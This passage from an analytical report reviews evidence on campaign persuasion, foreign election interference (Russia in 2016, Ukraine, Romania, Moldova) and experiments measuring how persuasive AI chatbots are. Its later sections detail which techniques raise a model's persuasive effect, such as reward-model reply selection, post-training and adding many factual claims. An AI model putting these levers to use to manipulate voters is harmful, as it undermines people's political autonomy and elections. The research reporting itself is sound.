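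| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, special election for state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

Campaigns also had clear effects in ballot measures and in primaries, where voters choose among candidates of the same party. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, visits from Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. By the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was still 9 points, but there were too few responses to rule out no effect.

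Advertising experiments give similar results. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which 34,000 people watched either real campaign ads or an ad for car insurance. On average, a campaign ad moved the target candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

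Coppock and colleagues found little sign that these averages hid large effects on particular people. Independents were no easier to persuade than partisans, and attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Party ads had no detectable effect in three experiments with 3,346 people during Canada's 2025 federal election.

Some ads work better than others. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024) analyses 617 ads that American campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Immediately after viewing, the average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Ads were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average, but theories of persuasion did little to predict which ones would do well, and features that helped in 2018 did not help in 2020. An AI could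 therefore probably not work out the best message from general knowledge of psychology. It would have to test messages on the voters concerned, though it could write and test thousands of them cheaply.

### Tests of whole campaigns

One extra ad may do little even if a whole campaign matters. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a whole campaign in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. For the six weeks before the 2020 US election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of some of the study's roughly 63,000 participants. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

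The ads could still have shifted enough votes to decide a close state, because Allcott and colleagues could only rule out a change of more than about 2.7 points in the gap between Donald Trump's vote and Joe Biden's. Only 26% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw tried to persuade, while 46% asked for donations, and most of the ads went to the party's own supporters.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media ads against Trump, aimed at persuadable voters in five battleground states. The programme had no detectable effect on average turnout, but the paper estimates that it raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*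 (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who saw undisclosed ads discouraging voting in 2016 were less likely to vote. But the advertisers chose whom to target, and those people might have been less likely to vote even without the ads.

### Why the effects stay small

People ignore most political messages, and they doubt many of those they notice. In autumn 2024, a public information campaign in the Houston area sent videos, texts and postcards about election safeguards to about half of 148,000 conservative voters likely to distrust elections. It did not raise their general confidence in elections, although similar messages had worked well in survey experiments, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. Unlike survey participants, voters in Houston could throw the postcards away unread. People who suspect officials of rigging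 elections also have little reason to believe their assurances. The experiment can't show whether inattention or distrust mattered more.

Kalla and Broockman put more weight on party loyalty than on inattention, which does not explain the canvassing results because those voters had talked to someone at their door. The party label tells most voters which candidate is likely to share their views, and few Americans now have strong views that favour the other party. In 2008 an abortion-rights group found some who did by surveying voters in Oregon. It then wrote only to supporters of abortion rights, many of whom did not know that their Republican senator disagreed with them. The letters moved the vote by about 4 points. Most voters don't answer such surveys, so campaigns can rarely copy this method. An AI that could infer the same information from people's online behaviour would remove part of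 that obstacle.

Party loyalty is also only a partial explanation for campaigns' small effects. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential race. Messages had more effect when they were about the candidate voters knew less about, and some voters abandoned their own party's candidate. Broockman and Kalla conclude that campaigns often fail because voters already know most of what campaigns tell them. If so, voters' opinions on foreign policy questions they have barely considered should be easier to influence than their vote for president.

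Competing messages also weaken persuasion. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, warn that many studies overstate the power of campaigns because they test one message without the competing messages of real politics. But forgetting may weaken persuasion as much as an opponent's reply does. In an experiment before the 2024 election, Laura Uribe found that official videos about election security increased trust even when a claim of fraud followed them, but the increase had disappeared a week later.

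### Where persuasion has worked

Some conversations have had lasting effects. In 2015, canvassers in Miami spent about ten minutes talking with voters about transgender people. They listened without judging and asked voters to recall a time when others had treated them badly for being different. In a placebo-controlled experiment, Broockman and Kalla found that this "deep canvassing" made feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and the change lasted at least three months. Later experiments on attitudes to immigrants found smaller effects that also lasted for months, but only when canvassers and voters exchanged personal stories. Deep canvassing is expensive because each conversation takes a trained person's time, a cost that AI could largely remove. However, these experiments changed feelings about a group of people, which may be easier than getting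 someone to vote against their party.

Partisan broadcasters reach people every day for years, which no experiment on a single ad can reproduce. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable carried Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where it did not. The channel added 0.4 to 0.7 points to the Republican share of the presidential vote. Television had a much larger effect in Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by about 9 points. That party was only a few months old, so few voters had any loyalty to it. Neither study randomised access, but both compared otherwise similar places.

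Public opinion can also move quickly when party leaders change position. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters often adopt the policies of a politician they already like, rather than choosing politicians for their policies. According to Gallup, the share of Republicans with a favourable view of Vladimir Putin rose from 12% in 2015 to 32% in 2017, while Trump repeatedly praised him. A foreign state that won over one party leader might therefore gain the support of millions of that leader's followers without persuading them itself.

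Authoritarian governments can persuade more effectively by silencing their opponents. Before 1933, German governments kept the Nazis off the radio, and Maja Adena and colleagues found that the Nazi vote grew more slowly where more people could listen. Hitler took over the radio when he became chancellor in January 1933, and by the March election radio access was helping his party. Even then, antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, and backfired in places without one. A foreign attacker rarely has such a monopoly, because the target country's politicians and journalists can respond.

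### Are people hard to move, or do rival campaigns cancel out?

Small effects could mean that people are hard to persuade, whoever is trying, or that campaigns are powerful but evenly matched.

Kalla and Broockman reject the simplest version of the second explanation. A rival campaign does not know which voters are in the treatment group, so it cannot aim its reply at them alone. If canvassing worked, the treated voters would still differ from the control group.

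Competition could keep measured effects small in another way, because an experiment measures the effect of one more message on top of everything voters have already heard. Suppose that *n* messages from one side move the gap between the candidates by ln(1 + *n*) points in its favour, with each message adding less than the last. If both sides send 100 messages, their effects cancel, and one more message from either side moves the gap by only 0.01 points, far too little for an experiment to detect. But if one side had sent nothing, the other would lead by ln(101), or 4.6 points.

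Some evidence fits this picture. Contacting voters works before they have heard both sides, and little-known candidates are easier to help or harm. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), whose own online ads barely changed the vote, cite a study of television advertising by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti as an exception. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared neighbouring counties that received different numbers of ads from each party. An advertising advantage of one standard deviation widened the gap in vote share by about half a percentage point.

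Other results suggest that people really are hard to persuade. Most voters in Working America's studies had received no other persuasive visit, so canvassers were not repeating what a rival had just told them. Ads in the 2016 experiments worked about as well in battleground states, where people see far more of them, as elsewhere. Facebook users mostly saw ads from their own party, so opposing ads cancelling each other out is unlikely to explain why Meta's removal of ads had no detectable effect. Both explanations are probably partly right, with loyalty limiting the effect of even an unopposed campaign and competition reducing it further.

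If campaign effects are small because people are hard to move, better messages will meet the same resistance, but if they are small because rival campaigns balance each other, an AI that only one side has could upset that balance. In the example above, suppose an AI makes each of one side's 100 messages as effective as ten. That side's total rises from ln(101) to ln(1,001), or from 4.6 to 6.9 points, which puts it 2.3 points ahead. This lead would decide a close election, but it is only half of what the same side would gain without AI if its opponent sent no messages.

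A foreign state might therefore be most persuasive on questions that the target country's parties ignore, such as the renewal of a little-known basing agreement. Voters would have no party position to follow and would hear few opposing arguments. The advantage would shrink once politicians noticed the campaign and took sides.

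## Measured effects of foreign interference on attitudes and votes

Because it would be unethical to run a foreign influence operation on a real electorate as an experiment, researchers have compared many elections, studied places where a foreign broadcast happens to reach some villages and not others, and linked people's survey answers to their social media feeds. These methods give weaker evidence than the randomised experiments on domestic campaigns, most of which found small effects.

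Foreign interference may persuade people to change their views or votes, make rival camps more hostile to each other, reduce trust in elections, or change what voters and journalists pay attention to, which political scientists call agenda-setting. An operation may have any of the last three effects without persuading anyone.

### Great powers in other countries' elections

In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), the political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in a national election between 1946 and 2000. That is about one in nine of the period's competitive elections. He later found more than 180 since the Second World War, according to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*. The methods included secret campaign money, damaging leaks, forgeries, and public threats to cut off aid.

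Levin estimated how much intervention by a great power changed election results, starting from a standard model that predicts a governing party's vote from its previous result, economic growth and similar factors. Across 698 elections in 121 countries, intervention raised the aided side's vote share by an average of 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.6. A shift of that size from winner to loser would have reversed half of the 14 US presidential elections he considered.

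Overt interventions, which voters knew about, added 5.4 points. Covert ones added 2.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in his main model. The estimates are too imprecise to show that overt interventions work better. If the two estimates are independent, the 3.2-point gap between them has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The estimate for Soviet and Russian interventions alone, 3.3 points, was not statistically distinguishable from zero either.

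Levin argues that the difference arises because a great power can openly promise or threaten more than any local politician can, whereas a covert operation has to stay small enough to deny. In 2000 the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions on Yugoslavia if Slobodan Milošević lost the presidency. In *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (2017), Levin estimates that the American intervention raised the first-round vote of Milošević's main opponent, Vojislav Kostunica, from 46.5% to 51.7%. This estimate comes from his general model, not from evidence about how Yugoslavs reacted. The promise gave voters a material reason to switch, and an AI could not have made the end of sanctions worth more to them by wording the promise better.

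Great powers also choose where to intervene. They avoid hopeless candidates, and candidates who expect to win tend to refuse help because it comes with obligations. Interventions therefore cluster in close races, where three points matter most. This choice could bias the estimate in either direction. If a foreign power backs a candidate whose support is already rising, the estimate may include some of that rise. If it backs one whose support is falling, the estimate may understate the effect of its help. Levin reran the analysis on 139 elections matched on factors such as economic growth and estimated an effect of 3.5 points. But matching reliably adjusts only for measured factors, and his main models do not include opinion polls from before each intervention.

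Most interventions are "inside jobs" carried out with local elites, Levin says in an interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute. The local partner tells the foreign power what voters want and what would offend them. In a country's first competitive elections, where politicians have little experience of their voters, intervention usually backfired, costing the aided side 6.7 points on average, according to *Dragging Them over the Finish Line*, a chapter of Levin's later book. An AI that understood a foreign electorate well might replace some of the partner's advice, but the foreign power would still need a candidate worth helping.

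### Broadcasts that cross a border

In 2014 Ukraine took Russian channels off its cable networks, but many households near the border could still receive them with an aerial. Terrain affects reception, so neighbouring places could differ in their access to Russian television for reasons unrelated to politics. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used these differences to study the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties, mainly by changing voters' preferences rather than who turned out.

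Russian television had the largest effect on people who already leaned towards Russia. It had a weaker effect on strongly pro-Western voters, and to some extent drove them further from Russia. In *When does Russian propaganda work*, Peisakhin and Rozenas conclude that the broadcasts pushed both sides towards the extremes. Pro-Western politicians still won the presidency and a majority in parliament.

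Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Donetsk don't tell*, compared television with social media by surveying 903 people across Ukraine before the full-scale invasion of 2022. They asked about 15 claims that Russia had promoted, including that Western capitalists wanted to buy up Ukraine's land. Regular viewers of three channels owned by Viktor Medvedchuk, an ally of Vladimir Putin, were more likely than other people to agree with 14 of the 15. Followers of five anonymous Telegram channels were no more likely to agree with any of them. Followers of partisan YouTube channels had heard many of the claims but were no more likely to believe them.

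People may have watched Medvedchuk's channels because they already agreed with them. About 18% of respondents agreed with claims they had rarely or never heard, so the claims evidently fitted views many Ukrainians already held. Regular viewers were only 13% more likely than others to want closer relations with Russia. Television's advantage may also have been temporary, since Ukraine shut down Medvedchuk's channels in 2021. A reply called *Donetsk May Tell* disputes the ranking partly because of such restrictions.

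Serbian public radio was meant for listeners in Serbia, but many Croats near the border also listened, mostly to its non-political programmes. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, found that Croatian villages with reception gave more votes to extreme nationalist parties and had more anti-Serb graffiti. In a laboratory experiment, hearing the radio also made Croats more hostile to Serbs. The broadcasters probably never intended these effects. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, attributes part of the change in votes to people who switched from a moderate nationalist party.

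Signal studies compare places with and without reception, so they miss any effect that is the same in both. If Russian television had alarmed politicians in Kyiv into changing a national policy, the change would have applied equally in every village and the comparison would not have shown it.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 US election

During the 2016 campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with posts from the accounts those users followed, to find out who saw the agency's posts and whether the posts had any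 effect. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of these posts in the eight months before the election.

1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the campaign's last month, users' feeds contained an average of about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, though the typical user's feed contained no Russian posts.

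Eady and colleagues compared people's answers in April with their answers just before the election and with how they voted. Greater exposure was not associated with meaningful changes in their positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. The estimated effect on the Trump vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

An effect at the top of that range could have decided Michigan but not the election. If 0.78% of Twitter users had switched from Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, the gap between the candidates would have moved by 1.56 points among Twitter users. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so the gap in the whole electorate would have moved by about 0.33 points, assuming Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else. If the effect was the same in every state, it would have exceeded Trump's margin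 in Michigan (0.23 points) but not in Wisconsin (0.77 points), and Clinton would not have won the election with Michigan alone.

This study could not show which posts people read, and it did not cover Facebook or Instagram. Users were not randomly assigned to see the posts, so some other difference between them could have hidden an effect.

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter often, over a later period, October and November 2017. They found that interacting with Russian accounts had no significant effect on six measures, including ideology and hostility to the other party. But the main analysis had only 44 people who first interacted with a Russian account between the two surveys. A simple comparison between them and the 1,106 people in the control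 group would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make smaller differences detectable, but the study could still easily have missed effects as small as those of most campaign advertising. A longer-term analysis of ideology alone, with up to 213 people who had interacted with the accounts, also found no effect.

One study did find signs of an effect. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found that the accounts posted 35% less on Russian public holidays. On 15 such holidays before the 2016 election, betting markets put the Republicans' chance of winning about one percentage point lower than on the surrounding days. Betting odds measure traders' expectations, not votes. It also seems unlikely that one quiet day on Twitter would change how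 people meant to vote months later, and with only 15 holidays the pattern could have another cause.

The Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts mainly reached strong Republicans, most of whom probably already supported Trump. An AI might reach more undecided voters, but domestic campaigns that target persuadable voters have usually changed few of their minds.

### Stolen emails and the news

Eady and colleagues say that their result does not cover Russia's hacking. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published them. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argues in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian interference probably decided the election, and the stolen emails are central to her case.

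Jamieson argues that the leaked emails influenced the campaign by helping to set the news agenda. On 7 October 2016 the *Washington Post* published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women, and within an hour WikiLeaks began releasing Podesta's emails. The emails gave journalists a month of stories about Clinton. In the last two televised debates, the moderators asked her about leaked extracts from her paid speeches, including a remark that politicians need both a public and a private position. Jamieson reports that people who watched those debates were more likely than others to think Clinton said one thing in public and another in private. Unlike the fake accounts, the debates reached tens of millions of people, many of them undecided, through journalists they had some reason to trust.

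Experimental evidence indicates that news coverage can influence which subjects people discuss. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White arranged for groups of mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on a chosen subject in randomly selected weeks. Over the week, the stories increased the number of social media posts on the subject by about 63% of the number posted on a normal day. Opinion in those posts also moved about 2 points in the direction of the articles.

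The evidence that the leaks changed votes is much weaker. People who watch debates differ from people who don't. On 28 October the FBI's director, James Comey, announced that the bureau was examining more of Clinton's own emails, and many voters may have confused that story with the leaks. Coverage of the leaks also reached the whole country, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Jamieson plausibly explains how the leaks could have mattered, but many other things could also have decided such a close election.

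The media's response also matters. Two days before the 2017 French presidential run-off, hackers released a large set of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The electoral commission asked the media not to publish the contents, most outlets complied, and Macron won with 66% of the vote. He had already been far ahead, so this does not show that the restraint changed the outcome. An AI could search a stolen archive for damaging passages in minutes, but editors would still decide how much attention to give them.

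### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote, far more than most polls had predicted. He had declared no campaign spending, but videos promoting him had spread rapidly on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

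The court acted after President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and about $381,000 in payments to influencers from a single TikTok user. The documents also compared the campaign to Russian operations in neighbouring countries. They were considerable evidence of hidden, paid promotion, but not of who had organised it. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. Nobody has shown how many votes the promotion won him. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

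The annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election is still disputed. Two years later there is no official report, according to the headline of Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026). Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) says each camp has found its own arguments because nobody has offered a convincing explanation based on clear evidence. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the annulment a black stain on the court's history in an interview with Novacovici and Hera (2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*). In November 2026 AUR, a nationalist opposition party, published its own report. The president's office replied that it added nothing new to the legal debate (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*).

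In August 2026 Romania's High Court cleared the way for the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others on charges of actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Prosecutors allege a plan to cause violent unrest after the annulment, so even a conviction would not show that Russia had changed the result of the first round.

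The annulment changed the outcome far more clearly than any foreign message did. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025. George Simion, AUR's leader, won 41% in the first round, compared with about 37% for him and Georgescu together in the annulled one. He lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%. The hard-right vote did not shrink under much closer scrutiny of social media, which suggests that most of it had domestic causes, though anger at the annulment may have added to it. If Moscow wanted Georgescu as president, it failed. The court's decision and the lack of an explanation probably did more than the TikTok videos to make Romanians distrust their elections, which would have helped Moscow if that was its aim.

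### Moldova's 2025 election

Moldova expected interference in its parliamentary election of 28 September 2025 and acted before the vote. In October 2024, its voters had approved the goal of joining the European Union by about 10,000 votes, and police said that more than 130,000 people had received payments from a Russian-backed network. Before the 2025 election, President Maia Sandu accused Russia of spending hundreds of millions of euros to buy votes and spread propaganda.

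Independent reporting supports some of these claims. An undercover BBC reporter joined a network that promised to pay people for posting pro-Russian material, and the BBC linked it to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch. The BBC found that the network's TikTok accounts had received more than 23 million views since January, in a country of about 2.4 million people. The figure for Russia's total spending and the alleged plot to start riots, over which police detained 74 people, remain claims by the Moldovan government.

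Sandu's party won 50.2% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, while the main pro-Russian bloc won 24%. Russia did not get the result it wanted, but its campaign may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how Moldovans would have voted without it.

The government's response may also have affected the result. Two days before the vote, the electoral commission excluded two pro-Russian parties. The authorities opened about 300 polling stations abroad but only two in Russia, and votes from abroad lifted Sandu's party above 50%. Warnings about Moscow may also have raised turnout among the party's supporters. Most of these measures had reasonable grounds in security or party-funding law, but because of them the result can't be treated as a measure of resistance to propaganda alone.

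### Division and distrust

Increasing division should be easier than changing votes, because an attacker can reinforce what each side already believes. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency used two Facebook pages to call opposing rallies at the same Islamic centre in Houston, and both attracted real protesters. The rallies show that the agency could bring out a few dozen people, but they don't show that it made the country more divided. The study by Bail and colleagues tested directly for greater hostility between the parties and found none, though its main comparison included only 44 people.

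News of interference can itself divide people. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described foreign interventions in a future US election to Americans. Respondents were more likely to condemn the intervention and lose faith in democracy if the foreign power had helped the opposing party. Daniel Corstange and Nikolay Marinov found a similar split in Lebanon in 2009. When told that a foreign power had openly taken sides, supporters of the favoured side viewed that power more warmly and opponents viewed it more coldly. Both studies measured immediate reactions to a description, so they don't show how long the division lasts or whether it changes what people do.

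Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. Nobody has measured this effect separately, and American politicians gave voters many other reasons to distrust elections after 2016. If they are right, an attacker gains from being caught, and a government that exaggerates a foreign operation adds to the damage.

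It is also hard to get a particular decision from a rival state by dividing its public. Russian television polarised Ukrainians in 2014, yet Ukraine moved closer to the West. A state that wants a rival to give up territory or leave an alliance needs the rival's government to agree and make the agreement last, which the government of a bitterly divided country may be unable to do.

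## Laboratory experiments on how persuasive AI is

Humans wrote the posts and broadcasts in nearly all the foreign campaigns that researchers have measured, so their small effects are weak evidence of what a more skilful persuader could do. Laboratory experiments test AI's persuasive skill directly by giving it several minutes of a willing listener's attention.

In the standard experiment, volunteers rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to one of two groups. In the treatment group, an AI tries to persuade them of a chosen position. In the control group, they typically chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics, which shows how far opinions would move without the AI's persuasion. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the second rating averages 61 in the treatment group and 50 in the control group, the AI's effect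 is 11 percentage points.

An average effect of 10 points on the 0 to 100 scale could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved. These two cases would affect a referendum differently, because the result depends on how many people switch sides. Some researchers therefore report the change in the share of people who support a policy, and those figures are not comparable with average shifts in points.

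In early experiments, AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies comparing the two, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Seven of their twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. The human persuaders were often weak too. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, for example, the human messages came from laypeople, not professional campaigners. Larger models also seemed to add little persuasive power. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports an experiment with 25,982 Americans and AI messages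 from 24 models.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Conversations with newer models had much larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, later published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. They could stop after two rounds of messages and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points.

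Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. One was post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. Another was a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. The system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

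| Change to the AI | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Reward model, added to open-source models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were probably much larger than GPT-4o, but the newest version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either. By the estimate in the table, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points, less than OpenAI gained by changing GPT-4o's post-training.

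The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-source model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government or a small group could do the same without a leading AI company's permission, although it would need records of many persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. Training models to imitate the roughly 9,000 most persuasive conversations did not clearly make them more persuasive.

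The researchers also tested eight sets of instructions, each based on a theory of persuasion. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to use deep canvassing, which has worked for human canvassers in Miami, worked worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The AI may have been bad at deep canvassing, or the method may be better at changing feelings about a group of people than opinions on policy.

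The best combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Voters during election campaigns

The 707 positions included many that participants had probably never thought about, whereas most voters already have an opinion of the main candidates for president. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during three national campaigns, in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that they recruited more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of campaign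 advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

Effects were much larger in the 2025 experiments in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), where chatbots moved opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points. The exchanges were short. In the American experiment, each participant and the chatbot traded three rounds of messages, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

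The smaller American effect fits the field experiments on campaigns, which suggest that messages have little effect on voters who already know the candidates well and are loyal to a party. A change in attitude also doesn't necessarily change a vote, since most Trump voters who warm to Harris by 4 points will still vote for Trump.

### Against campaign videos and expert persuaders

Joshua Kalla, whose field experiments had found that most campaign contact changes very few votes, has also tested AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four leading models with a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 points, and the models raised it by 20.3 points on average.

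On a second issue, the models argued against a $15 minimum wage, and their average effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the human comparison from an earlier study. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, the human video's effect was 5.9 points. The earlier study had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion, so the newer models seem to be more persuasive than the earlier ones.

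Part of the chatbots' advantage came from having more time with the listener. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, while a person speaking at an ordinary pace says about 150 words a minute. A campaign deciding how to spend its money would also have to consider that a video can reach people who never chose to watch it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by recruiting people with proven skill at persuasion, including debaters and canvassers. Their four experiments, between October 2025 and May 2026, produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose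 the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
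| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a person. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters.

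During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points after.

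Hackenburg and colleagues point out that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers. A diplomat who has known a counterpart for years also has an advantage that the debaters and canvassers lacked, because they were strangers to the people they tried to persuade.

### The quantity of information

The AI's lead disappeared in one version of the experiment, when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the human debaters. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When restricted to an average of 55 words and 92 seconds per message, the AI did about as well as the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval on the difference from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

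They think the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was also associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

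Each extra claim probably adds less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, or 0.17 points per claim. In the 2025 experiments, where conversations averaged fewer than six claims, the gain was 0.3 points per claim.

It is less clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little persuasion, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing. People may also assume that a long list means a strong case, without weighing each claim. Slowing the AI changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims, and a participant who waits 92 seconds for a reply has more time to think of objections.

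Other experiments give the explanation mixed support. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots became far less persuasive when they could not use facts. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts might make a model worse at conversation generally. In their second experiment, telling models to use information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had an AI rate each conversation for its use of sources and numbers, and found no clear relation between these ratings and how much people were persuaded. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relation to persuasion.

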